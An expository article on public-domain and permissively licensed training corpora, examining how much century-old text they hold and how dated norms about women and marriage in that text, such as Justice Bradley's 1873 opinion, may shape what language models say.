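# Older norms in public-domain and permissively licensed training corpora

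## Copyright-safe training data and the question of dated norms

A copyright-safe corpus is a collection of text for training language models that contains only public-domain works, which no copyright protects, and works whose owners let anyone reuse them. Developers assemble these collections to avoid copyright disputes. Because copyright lasts for decades, many of the books and newspapers that qualify are at least a century old and contain the opinions of their time about women, race, religion and many other subjects. A model trained on them could pick up those opinions.

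One such opinion is that a married woman should not have a career of her own. In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (83 U.S. 130), the US Supreme Court ruled in 1873 on the case of Myra Bradwell of Chicago, who had applied to the judges of Illinois for a licence to practise law. The report shows that she had the usual certificate of good character and the necessary qualifications. The Illinois judges refused her, at first because a married woman could not bind herself by contract, and then because the legislature had never imagined women as lawyers. The Supreme Court let the refusal stand on a narrow point about citizenship. Justice Joseph Bradley agreed with the result but gave different grounds, writing that family harmony was incompatible with a wife's taking up "a distinct and independent career". The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes that he traced the differences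 between the sexes to "the law of the Creator".

A sentence like Bradley's could reach a chatbot released today because American court opinions have no copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a training collection that draws on the Caselaw Access Project, an archive of 40 million pages of these opinions going back 365 years. A company can download the collection, train a model on it and release the model as an online assistant without anyone involved sharing Bradley's view or even having read it. A user might then ask the assistant whether to keep working after getting married.

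### From corpus to chatbot

Language models learn in two main stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens.

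If a passage says that a wife's proper place is in the home, training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "home" at the end of that sentence. The training loss does not depend on when someone wrote the passage or whether anyone still believes it, so a token from 1873 counts as much as one from 2023 unless the developer weights sources differently.

Old texts contain signs of their age, such as archaic spelling, legal formulas and the names of forgotten politicians. A model can reduce its training loss by learning that remarks about a wife's proper place appear alongside these signs and seldom elsewhere, in which case it has learned something about writing from that period. It could also carry the association over into everything it writes about wives. Only experiments can show which of these happens, and when.

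Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. It can extend a Victorian sermon from its opening, but it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. To make an assistant, developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen material, typically questions with good answers, or pairs of answers marked to show which one people prefer.

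Copyright-safe corpora hold little data for teaching a model to follow instructions. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) say in *Common Corpus* that their collection contains none. EleutherAI's announcement of the Common Pile, *The Common Pile v0.1*, lists openly licensed fine-tuning data as something its builders still want. An assistant's manners may therefore come from different, much newer texts than the rest of what it knows.

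### How old text qualifies

The public domain is a legal status, not a licence, as EleutherAI points out. A work may be in the public domain because its copyright has expired, because its owner gave up the rights, or because it never had copyright, like documents of the US federal government. Proof is often hard to find, because the status differs from country to country and few works carry a machine-readable mark of it.

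Owners who release a work under a permissive licence still hold the copyright. The Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), for instance, lets anyone copy, alter and share a work if they credit its author. Corpus builders disagree about which licences to accept. Kandpal and colleagues exclude licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Unlike other builders, they accept "share-alike" licences, which require any adaptation to carry the same terms. They also worry about "licence laundering", in which someone reposts a work they do not own under a licence they had no right to give.

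Old books can enter a corpus because their copyright has expired, but dated norms can also enter by other routes. Bradley's opinion was never under copyright. The Common Pile includes British House of Commons debates from 1918 onward, which are available under a modern open licence with terms much like those of CC BY. The official record, Hansard (1926), includes a written answer explaining that women in established civil service posts had to resign when they married.

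Most of this material began on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts page scans into text, makes mistakes. In the digitised version of the 1926 answer, women must "resiga" their appointments. The New Zealand Herald's *Commons Reject Bill* (1927) has a member of Parliament complaining about "married yomen". Human readers correct such words without noticing, but a program that searches for particular words can miss them, and a model in pretraining is trained to predict the error as if it were correct. According to EleutherAI, many of the Common Pile's books were processed with outdated OCR software, and current tools would do much better.

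### Why developers accept the restriction

Most of the web is under copyright, so a developer who follows these rules gives up a great deal of recent text. Developers do this partly to protect themselves legally. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and Kandpal and colleagues estimate that suits against model developers could result in billions of dollars in damages. American law also lets a copyright owner demand that a website remove a file. Such demands have led to the removal of whole datasets, including the book collection Books3 and EleutherAI's earlier corpus, the Pile. The Dutch model GEITje was also removed after complaints about its training corpus. Langlais and colleagues consider these removals a scientific loss as well as a legal nuisance, because nobody can repeat an experiment once its data is gone.

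Regulation also encourages the use of copyright-safe data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, cites pressure from the Act in its release announcement, *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024), and stresses that it has documented where every part of the collection comes from.

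Another reason to use public-domain and permissively licensed text is that builders who want to publish their corpus can share it with anyone. EleutherAI argues that research on bias, privacy and memorisation is impossible without access to training data, and that the lawsuits have done little to change what companies train on while making them much more secretive about it. Access also helps researchers trace dated norms, because someone who finds a model repeating Bradley can search for Bradley in the data.

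Five collections of this kind come up repeatedly:

- Common Corpus, from Pleias, is multilingual, and its largest part consists of public-domain books and newspapers.
- The Common Pile, which EleutherAI built with universities and companies, takes mainly English text from 30 sources that range from patents to video transcripts.
- KL3M, the subject of Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, rejects even share-alike licences and as a result consists almost entirely of government documents.
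- *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents volumes from Harvard Library, which its builders retrieved with the help of Google Books and with gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI.
- The newest is Dutch: van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, combine new Dutch collections with material that they rechecked from older corpora, Common Corpus included, so a text that one team admits can pass into another team's model.

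### Slurs, hostility and polite disapproval

Builders know that some of this text is objectionable, and several of them screen it. A list of banned words will find slurs, because a slur is a single word that demeans a group, but it will also flag many other uses of the listed words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of historical newspapers in which a common insult for women always meant a female dog or some other animal. The paper also reproduces a newspaper passage about the American South that prints a racial slur in quotation marks while attacking white people who thought manual labour beneath them.

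Openly hostile passages urge hatred, violence or exclusion, with or without slurs, so word lists are poor at detecting them. A classifier, a model that rates whole passages, is more likely to detect them, provided it was trained on similar writing.

A dated norm is a judgement about how people should live, or how others should treat them, that was common when someone wrote it down and that most people now reject. It can be expressed without abuse or hostility. The official answer of 1926 deals with staffing rules in the usual language of such rules. Bradley calls man "woman's protector and defender" and speaks of women's delicacy, presumably as a compliment. No list of banned words includes "domestic sphere", and a classifier trained to detect abuse finds none in these passages. To catch the norm, somebody has to look for the assumptions behind the passage.

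Arnett and colleagues had annotators ignore slurs and rate the bias that a passage stated or implied. The annotators severely marked down a cheerful column telling women to skip rope and stay slender, because they judged that it tied a woman's value to her appearance. A magazine could print much of that column today. Screening for assumptions rather than words depends on judgements that reasonable people will dispute.

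A text's age is no substitute for judgement either. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that husband and wife should be equals before the law and that a wife's property should be her own. In the same chapter, he wrote that in an otherwise just society it is not "a desirable custom" for a wife to add to the family's income by her labour. Filtering out everything from before 1900 would remove his argument for equality, while keeping the book would also keep his objection to wives earning. The House of Commons was still debating whether married women should work in 1927, when a supporter of a bill to protect their jobs claimed for them "the right to work" (Hansard, 1927). The bill failed, but a corpus that includes the debate contains both the norm and the case against it.

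### Describing a norm and endorsing it

A chatbot should know what Bradley thought. If a student asks why Illinois turned Bradwell away, a good answer explains the judges' reasoning in some detail. If a user asks whether a married woman should train as a lawyer, the same reasoning would be bad advice. A model describes a norm when it attributes it to a time or a person, and endorses the norm when it gives it as its own answer. ("Endorse" here refers only to the answer, whatever may or may not lie behind it.) A model can also endorse a norm implicitly, as when it is asked for a short story about newlyweds and has the wife give up her job without anyone in the story remarking on it.

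It is harder to distinguish a base model's default norms from imitation, because a base model has no settled voice and continues in the voice of the prompt. If the prompt is a paragraph of 1870s legal prose, a continuation full of 1870s opinions shows only that the model can imitate the period. A continuation of a prompt with no hint of period is more informative, because its norms are closer to the model's default.

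In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. GPT-4o was imitating the period. In a related test, some answers from modern models dropped the imitation to remark that something was not yet known in 1914. GPT-1914 has no such later knowledge to draw on, because its training data ends in 1914.

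Even experts in the period found the results awkward to judge. They had to decide, among other things, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" They were looking for authentic period attitudes, whereas someone testing a public chatbot wants to know whether those attitudes appear when nobody asked for them, which requires different prompts and a different standard of success.

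### Three questions

Langlais and colleagues write that training on old texts of this sort, if nobody filtered them, "would lead to the reproduction and circulation of harmful language". It is a reasonable thing to expect. It is also a prediction, and it rests on answers to three questions that need separate evidence:

- How much old text do copyright-safe corpora hold, and how much of it expresses prejudice or dated norms?
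- What does that text do to a model that learns from it, particularly when a large amount of modern text surrounds it?
- Does fine-tuning undo the effect, or does it only cover it up?

A model trained on a half-Victorian corpus could still present Victorian opinions as historical if it learns from the modern half to distinguish them from current ones. A small amount of old text could have a disproportionate effect if it makes up most of the corpus's material on marriage. A base model that readily continues Bradley's paragraph may, after fine-tuning, give ordinary advice to the user with an upcoming wedding, at least until someone phrases the question in a way the fine-tuning didn't cover.

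## How copyright terms set the age of the text

The age of the books in a copyright-safe corpus depends mainly on when copyright ends. In the United States, copyright in older published works lasts 95 years from publication and runs out at the end of the calendar year, so books and newspapers from 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. The cutoff moves forward one year every January, so it stays about 95 years behind the present. For works created since 1978, the term depends on the author's lifespan instead.

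Most European countries protect a work for 70 years after its author's death. Langlais and colleagues call this the most common approach among the signatories of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. The American and European rules can give very different dates for the same book. Virginia Woolf died in 1941, so *Three Guineas* (1938), her essay on war and women's place in the professions, has been in the public domain in Europe since 2012, but American copyright in it lasts until the end of 2033. Simone de Beauvoir died in 1986, so French copyright in *The Second Sex* (1949) lasts until the end of 2056, while American copyright lasts until the end of 2044.

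A developer who respects these terms can train a model on Bradley and on Mill, but not on de Beauvoir. Much of the writing that made Bradley's opinion look dated is still under copyright. It reaches a copyright-safe corpus only second-hand, for example through a Wikipedia article about de Beauvoir's book.

Some American works entered the public domain sooner. A work published before 1964 kept its copyright beyond 28 years only if the owner renewed it, and many owners never did. Finding these works requires checking renewals title by title, which Langlais and colleagues did not attempt because they lacked the legal expertise.

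### Text that is free from the start

US federal documents enter the public domain immediately because section 105 of the US copyright statute denies them copyright. *The KL3M Data Project* also relies on the "government edicts doctrine", which denies copyright to statutes and court opinions. The doctrine goes back to *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), and the Supreme Court returned to it in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Many other countries are more restrictive. Britain, for instance, keeps Crown copyright in many official works or makes them available only under licence.

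Program code, research papers and wikis get in by a different route, because their owners chose a permissive licence. This is a recent habit. Creative Commons issued its first licences in 2002, so nobody could have put one on a novel in 1955, and few heirs have done so since. The dates that Kandpal and colleagues give for the Common Pile reflect this. Its main set of research papers starts in 1970, its chat logs in 2004 and its discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub in 2011. They estimate that about half of the collection, measured in bytes, dates from 2020 or later. (The estimate leaves out the old books and the case law, which have no reliable dates.)

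This leaves a gap of about seventy years in books and newspapers. The corpora contain a great many from before 1931, but very few from later years until openly licensed books and news sites appear around the turn of the century. Official records cover the years between. Text from the 1950s, for example, is mostly court opinions, parliamentary debates and government manuals, such as the 1951 *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, which is in KL3M.

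Age and subject matter are therefore correlated. The recent text is largely code, patents, company filings and science, while the old text includes most of the novels and newspapers, where people wrote about courtship, servants, foreigners and church. Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on their data, the Common Pile, did well on science questions but badly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They cite research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, all scarce in the Common Pile. HellaSwag does not measure norms, but the low scores suggest that the corpus has little recent writing about ordinary life. If so, old text could make up a much larger share of a corpus's writing about marriage than of its tokens overall.

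### How much of each corpus is old

The four largest collections differ enormously in how many old books and newspapers they contain:

| Corpus | Total size | Public-domain books and newspapers | Largest other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 1,999 billion tokens | 886 billion tokens (44%) | Government and legal text |
| Common Pile, before filtering | 7,558 GB | 244 GB (3%) | Program code |
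| KL3M | 1,348 billion tokens | Close to none | Company filings |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion tokens | Nearly all | None |

Common Corpus includes 283 billion tokens of code, and old books and newspapers make up 52% of the rest. Comparing the sizes of the old subsets with the totals for each language puts the old share at roughly 49% for English, 68% for German and 74% for French. These figures are approximate because software assigned the languages and some newspapers mix several. A French model trained on all the French text in proportion would be trained on about three old tokens for every new one. Pleias screens the old text for toxic passages.

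Much of the public-domain text is older than the law requires. Langlais and colleagues used a publication cutoff of 1884 for newspapers and for books whose author they could not identify. The year appears to come from subtracting 70 twice from 2024. European copyright had ended for authors who died before 1954, and someone who published before 1884 would have had to live another 70 years to reach that date. They also applied the cutoff to whole subsets, including the Dutch, Italian and Polish ones. This excludes, for example, a Dutch novel from 1910 whose copyright has expired because its author died in 1920.

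The date ranges of other subsets depend on the libraries that supplied them and extend much later. The American newspapers date from 1690 to 1963, which would fit the old renewal rule, and the German ones from 1794 to 1957. One set of European newspapers extends to 1990. Expired copyright cannot explain the inclusion of a newspaper from 1990, so either someone gave permission or it should not be there. *The KL3M Data Project* claims that Common Corpus contains a good deal of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material, and that date range gives the claim some support.

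KL3M is at the other extreme, with 72% of its tokens coming from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Case law, the part most likely to contain opinions like Bradley's, accounts for about 1%. Even so, its builders had to use at least one old book, the 1910 second edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, because recent editions are under copyright. They justified the choice on the grounds that its definitions have been stable for centuries. That is probably true of most terms in property law, but less likely to be true of entries on husbands and wives in a dictionary published ten years before the US Constitution guaranteed women the vote.

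### From share of the corpus to share of training

The size of a source on disk is a poor guide to how much a model trains on it, because builders first filter each source and then decide how many times to train on it. A source's effective share is its filtered size times its number of passes, divided by the sum of that product over all sources.

Kandpal and colleagues publish every number needed to work this out for Comma v0.1-1T, a model they trained on about a trillion tokens from the Common Pile. Four of their sources consist of public-domain books:

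| Source | Raw size (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Passes | Tokens in training mix (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity Heritage Library | 96 | 35 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Library of Congress | 47.8 | 35.6 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Pre-1929 Books | 73.8 | 46.3 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Project Gutenberg | 26.2 | 20.1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| All four | 243.8 | 137.0 | | 21.0 |
| Whole corpus | 7,557.9 | 1,838.3 | | 999.3 |
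| Share of the four | 3.2% | 7.5% | | 2.1% |

Filtering more than doubles the share of old books, even though it removes 44% of their text, because it removes far more of everything else. Code shrinks by 95%, from 4,775 GB to 260 GB, mostly because the builders kept only a short list of programming languages and, within those languages, only well-documented or educational files.

The number of passes then lowers the share again. To set it, the team trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and compared the models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They gave more weight to sources whose models scored well, up to six passes for research papers and Wikipedia, and less to those whose models scored badly. With a quarter of a pass, the model trains on only a quarter of the text. Old books therefore have a low weight because of test scores, not because of their content on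 women or race.

Training ended with a short stage of 37.7 billion tokens from sources the team considered high-quality, and these included none of the four book sources. Old books make up about 2.0% of the tokens in the whole run.

Another developer could train on the same filtered files in very different proportions. Six passes over the books, with everything else unchanged, would raise their share to about 17%. A model "trained on the Common Pile" might therefore have seen very little Victorian prose or quite a lot, and readers can find out which only from the training recipe.

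The mix also contains old text outside its book collections. British parliamentary debates get six passes, so the 1927 Commons debate on married women's jobs counts six times, while a Project Gutenberg novel counts once. Parliament and the Caselaw Access Project together supply 33.8 billion tokens, more than the four book sources combined. Only some of that is period text, since both collections run close to the present. If all of it were old, period text would make up about 5.5% of the mix. Wikisource, a volunteer library of mostly transcribed public-domain works, adds an unknown amount more, because it is part of a group of wikis that also get six passes.

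### The age of the books and the official records

*Institutional Books 1.0* has the most detailed dates of any of these collections. Its builders took them from Harvard's catalogue and could date 729,604 of the 1,075,899 volumes. (They released 983,004 of these volumes, those with text and no known copyright, and expect the dates to be similar.) Of the volumes with a date:

- 4% are from before 1820.
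- 35% are from 1820 to 1879.
- 54% are from 1880 to 1919.
- 3% are from the 1920s.
- 3% are from 1930 or later.

The most common decade is 1900 to 1909, with 131,338 volumes. The number falls by about half in the next decade, to 66,737, and then to 22,601 in the 1920s. Copyright explains only part of this fall. When Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006, the American public-domain cutoff was the end of 1922, so many books from the 1920s were still protected. Books from the 1910s were already in the public domain in the United States, so the drop in that decade must have other causes, such as which books Harvard owned and which of them were scanned.

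The typical old book in such a corpus is therefore late Victorian or Edwardian. Modern readers can follow it without help, and it has fewer odd spellings and forgotten names that a model could use to distinguish it from modern prose. These books date from the height of empire and the campaign for women's votes, so they contain a lot of argument on both sides of questions that have since been settled.

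The legal records have no such peak and gap. According to Langlais and colleagues, the Caselaw Access Project runs up to 2020. The Common Pile's patents go back to the eighteenth century, while its House of Lords debates begin only with the reform of 1999, some eighty years after its Commons debates. This continuity matters because later judges discuss earlier ones. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), Justice William Brennan quoted Bradley's opinion as an example of "romantic paternalism" and rejected it. A corpus of case law therefore contains Bradley's words at least twice, once as a judge's own view and once as a view another judge condemned. A corpus of books that stops in 1930 seldom contains the second kind of passage.

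### Whose writing survived

Copyright determines which books are free to use, but a book can enter a corpus only if a library kept it and someone scanned it. *Institutional Books 1.0* warns users that collecting "is not always neutral" and that nobody assembled its volumes to give a balanced view of any topic. Harvard bought books for its professors and students. About half of the volumes have a subject heading in the catalogue, and the most common is law reports, followed by law, science, education and botany. English accounts for 47% of the volumes, German for 15% and French for 13%.

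Writers in 1900 whose books were published and reached university libraries were unrepresentative of people at the time. Most were presumably educated men from Europe and North America. The collection contains many of their opinions about servants and colonial subjects, but little of what the servants thought of them. Even a perfectly accurate model of this text would reproduce the views of a narrow group. This problem is separate from the text's age and would remain if all the books were new.

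Digitisation also affects which texts are included. Langlais and colleagues relied heavily on national libraries that offer their scans for bulk download, which favours the countries that have such libraries. New Zealand's newspapers supply 12.6 billion tokens, more than the Portuguese, Dutch, Danish, Serbian, Czech and Greek subsets combined. Latin books supply 27.2 billion tokens, 1.5 times as many as Italian books.

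Checking copyright also favours well-known writers. The same team looked up authors' dates of death by matching them against Wikidata, a public database closely linked to Wikipedia. A European novelist with an entry there can in principle qualify with a book from the 1940s, while an obscure one whose date of death nobody has recorded qualifies only with books from before 1884. The rule is a sensible legal precaution, but it also means that little-known writers, if they appear at all, appear with their oldest work.

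A login requirement alone can keep text out of a corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from periodicals. It contains nothing from the best collection of the Polish press from those years, which belongs to the national library, because the library's text service required a login when Kocur gathered the corpus in the summer of 2026. By November the same files were open to anyone. Kocur's filters also excluded other material for technical reasons, including many bilingual gazettes from the period of Russian rule, because they contained too much Cyrillic script.

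Popular works may also be counted more than once. Deduplication software looks for long runs of identical words, but Kocur notes that a clean transcription and a scan of an older edition can share too few for the software to match them. The Harvard team left likely duplicates in place because they could not check them all by hand. Langlais and colleagues, however, found hardly any duplicates in early tests and suggest that large libraries avoid scanning what others have already scanned. Neither finding shows how often different editions of the same book appear.

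### Why catalogue dates mislead

All of these figures for age depend on library catalogues, which date a reprint by when it was reprinted. A volume of sermons from 1840 that a publisher reissued in 1905 counts as a book from 1905, although its opinions are two generations older. These errors make a collection's norms look more recent than they are.

Magazines, journals and other serials cause a different error. Their catalogue entry usually covers the publication's whole run, so a volume from 1915 may be dated 1850, the year of the first issue. The Harvard team left serials out of their count for this reason. They also dropped entries whose dates had missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the nineteenth century. Together with undated volumes, these exclusions removed 32% of the collection, so the percentages above describe about two thirds of it. The excluded third probably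 contains many periodicals, whose ages could be quite different.

Kocur checked dates more thoroughly than most, because its models were meant to train on nothing later than 1918. Among 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 were scans from a lending collection of modern books under copyright, though nothing looked wrong with their catalogue dates. An online library of Polish literature had filed its texts by the period of the original work, which let in 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Searching the text for years after 1918 helps, but old print produces false alarms. In one encyclopedia, 1289 was scanned as 1989, and a newspaper item about a loan from 1908 correctly gave 1968 as the year of the last repayment.

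Modern words also get into old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a corpus of English from 1700 to 1913, with 98% of it from Institutional Books. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that librarians had added later.

These leaks are small. After cleaning, Kocur puts the later text from the literature library at no more than 0.38% of the corpus. That could matter a great deal to someone who wants a model with no knowledge of the First World War's aftermath, but it barely changes an estimate of how much of Common Corpus is old. Reprints are more of a problem for a developer who hopes to remove dated norms by filtering out texts with old dates. Dropping everything the catalogue dates before 1900 would still keep the 1905 reprint of the 1840 sermons.

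## How old text shapes what a model says

Misdating a reprint makes little difference to the model, because pretraining normally uses the text without its catalogue entry. The model can learn the age of an opinion only from the wording around it.

### From frequency to probability

Suppose a corpus contains 100 old passages that ask whether a wife should keep her job, and 80 of them answer no. (The numbers in this example are invented, here and further on.) If the model gives "no" a probability of p each time, its average penalty over the 100 passages is

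−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

When the model gives "no" a probability p of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.69. At p = 0.99 it rises to 0.93, because the 20 passages that answer "yes" are now penalized heavily. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when p = 0.8, which is the frequency of "no" in the text. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the proportions of opinion in its corpus rather than settle on the majority view.

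Real corpora seldom repeat a question in the same words. But a model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so training on a sermon, a novel and a court opinion that express the same judgement in different words will tend to change those parameters in similar ways. The model can therefore become likely to express that judgement even in wording that no book used.

What a model says depends on how often people wrote something down, which is not the same as how many believed it. People may rarely have stated a norm that nobody questioned, but it would still appear in the plots of novels where the heroine marries and nobody mentions her work again.

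A software setting determines how the model's probabilities become an answer. If the software draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, "no" comes up about 80% of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, "no" comes up every time. When there are only two possible answers, this second setting never produces one with a probability of 40%. Two people testing the same model with different settings could therefore report very different norms.

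### Why a model also learns the era

If the training data also includes 100 modern passages on the same question, of which only 5 answer no, a model that ignores style does best by giving "no" its overall frequency, 42.5%, for an average penalty of 0.68. A model that gives "no" 80% after old-sounding text and 5% after modern text lowers the penalty to 0.35. Because this nearly halves the penalty, training strongly favors using spelling, sentence length and forms of address as cues.

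The incentive to tell the eras apart is weaker when old text is scarce. If only 2% of the passages are old, doing so lowers the average penalty by just 0.04. However, a model trained on such a corpus also has fewer dated answers to keep separate.

Models learn to connect content with dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 18 models on facts that were true only for a certain period. The prompts named a year. On average, the models gave the correct answer its highest probability when that year fell within the period, and the probability declined gradually as the year moved further outside it. Even models with fewer than 500 million parameters did better than chance.

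*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year each model treats as the present, using only the verb tenses the model associates with different years. Across 13 models, two versions of this estimate differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 and 0.75 years. The models the paper lists, such as Pythia and Falcon, were trained mostly on recent web text. A model whose training text clusters around 1905 and 2020 might not have such a clear present year.

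### A simple mixture

If a model separates eras perfectly, its answers follow a short formula:

P(y|x) = Σ P(e|x) P(y|x,e)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and e is an era. P(e|x) is how strongly the prompt suggests that era, and P(y|x,e) is how likely the answer is in text from that era. The formula multiplies the two for each era and adds up the results.

In the same invented figures, the dated answer appears 80% of the time in period text and 5% in modern text. If the prompt makes the old era 2% likely, the probability of the dated answer is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%. If the prompt makes the old era 46% likely, the probability is 0.46 × 0.80 + 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.395, or 39.5%. The probability stays between 5% and 80% for any prompt.

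The weight on the old era depends partly on how much of the corpus is old. If a prompt's wording is equally common in old and modern text, the weight equals the old share of the corpus, which for old books is about 2% in Comma's training mix and 44% in Common Corpus. More precisely, it equals the old share of the writing on that subject, which could be much higher. Wording that is more common in one era can change the weight a lot. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the old era are its odds in the corpus times the wording's frequency in old text divided by its frequency in modern text. Starting from a 2% share, a phrase 42 times as common in old text raises the weight to 46%.

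In the other direction, a prompt that mentions a smartphone rules out the old era almost entirely, and the dated answer falls to 5%. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice write in an obviously modern way, so a model that separated eras well would seldom give them a Victorian answer. The exceptions are likely to be questions about subjects that sound old. "Should a wife obey her husband?" has no archaic spelling, but people presumably phrased the question that way far more often in 1880 than they do now.

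Under the formula, neutral prompts alone can't show whether a model blends the eras or separates them. A model that blends them completely and gives the dated answer 39.5% of the time on every prompt will behave the same on a neutral prompt as a model that separates them and gives the old era a weight of 46%. Telling the two apart requires prompts with clear signs of one period or the other. For the user with the smartphone, the first model gives the dated answer 39.5% of the time and the second gives it 5% of the time.

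### What a change of phrasing does

Luo and colleagues changed the wording of HellaSwag to that of a different period while trying to keep the task the same. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. The benchmark's 10,042 examples come from modern sources, so a historical model might do badly because it lacks modern knowledge or because the English is unfamiliar.

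To separate these explanations, they first removed examples that needed knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 scenes of cooking, fishing, animal care and family life. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite some of these in older prose, which produced 2,048 examples. Someone baking cookies, for example, might become someone baking biscuits at the hearth.

They tested TypewriterLM, their own model of English up to 1913, along with two other historical models and two modern ones:

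| Model | Training text ends | Score, modern wording | Score, period wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing the modern topics made almost no difference, except for a small gain for Talkie. Rewriting then helped two of the three historical models and hurt both modern ones. Talkie, the third historical model, gained a little more, but too little to distinguish from chance. Qwen's lead over Talkie shrank from 15 points to under 2.

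If the rewriting had simply made the examples harder, the historical models should have lost points too. The size of the changes is less certain than their direction, because the scores for modern wording appear to cover all 5,362 scenes and those for period wording only 2,048. The period prose was also written by a modern model imitating the style. Still, the results show that a model's predictions about the same kind of scene depend on whether the wording resembles its training text. The scenes test predictions about what happens next, for example when someone bakes biscuits, so the results don't show whether wording also affects what a model says about who ought to do the baking.

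Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test with *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of the setting, such as the date and the kind of writer whose answer the model should give. In one experiment, they shuffled these descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received each question with the wrong setting. Its score for writing requested passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores for filling gaps and for knowledge fell by 6 and 7 points. The model was clearly using the descriptions, but they also specified things like nationality, occupation and genre, so the date accounts for only part of the effect.

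The same benchmark shows how strongly training text affects the probabilities a model gives to different wordings. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, Talkie's base model gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. Talkie web, a model of the same size trained on modern web text, did so 18.2% of the time. Some modern models did worse than random guessing because they gave a wrong answer in modern English a higher probability than the right one in period English. Fine-tuning on period text raised the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small modern model, from 8.6% to 36.2%.

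### Where the mixture breaks down

When Underwood and colleagues had GPT-4o continue passages from 1905 to 1914, another model estimated the date of each continuation from its style, and the estimates clustered in the twenty-first century. The formula implies that a long passage of Edwardian prose should instead put nearly all the weight on the Edwardian era. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. On a measure where 0 means that the estimated dates are distributed just like those of the real passages, it scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, against 0.006 for the small historical model GPT-1914.

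Fine-tuning as an assistant may have fixed GPT-4o's style too firmly for a prompt to change. Newer models are much better at matching the style of a period. In *Chronologic*, GPT-4o's answers sounded 79 years too late on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were only 4 years off. A model that fails to write in the style of 1910 may therefore still have learned that style.

A model can place its prose in the right period and still get the period's attitudes wrong. In the same work, Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from present-day social norms. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women may become improbably pious. This is probably because modern models also learn about the past from modern writing, including historical novels and jokes about Victorians. In the terms of the formula, the model's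 old era is then a blend of period text and later ideas about the period. That blend could yield dated answers more often than the period's own books did, and removing the old books from the corpus would not eliminate it.

A historical model also does not keep the eras in its training text neatly separate. Talkie was trained on nothing later than 1930, yet its base model's answers were on average about 30 years too late for the requested date, and its fine-tuned version's were about 13 years too late. *Chronologic* suggests that this is because more of Talkie's training text comes from the later decades. Texts from 1840 and 1925 differ a good deal on women's work, so a model that cannot keep to the requested decade will probably mix up their norms too.

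Some answers from TypewriterLM show the same pattern for single words. Luo and colleagues asked a fine-tuned version what various words meant, without specifying a date. It described a train as a line of cars behind a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses. For "matches" it gave the sense of adjusting things in competition and left out the kind that light fires. These few answers suggest that a model's answers to undated questions don't all reflect the same decade. The period may vary by word or topic, so a model could give a fairly modern answer about women's education and a much older one about divorce.

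### Fine-tuning on old text

A small amount of old text can change the period a model writes in. After Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on roughly 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914, its continuations matched the dates of the real ones almost exactly, with a score of 0.002. Two thousand passages are far too few to teach a model the English of that decade from nothing, so the model more plausibly learned the style in pretraining and fine-tuning increased the weight on it. But in a similar experiment with about 200 training passages, human experts who were asked to find the real passage among four chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30%.

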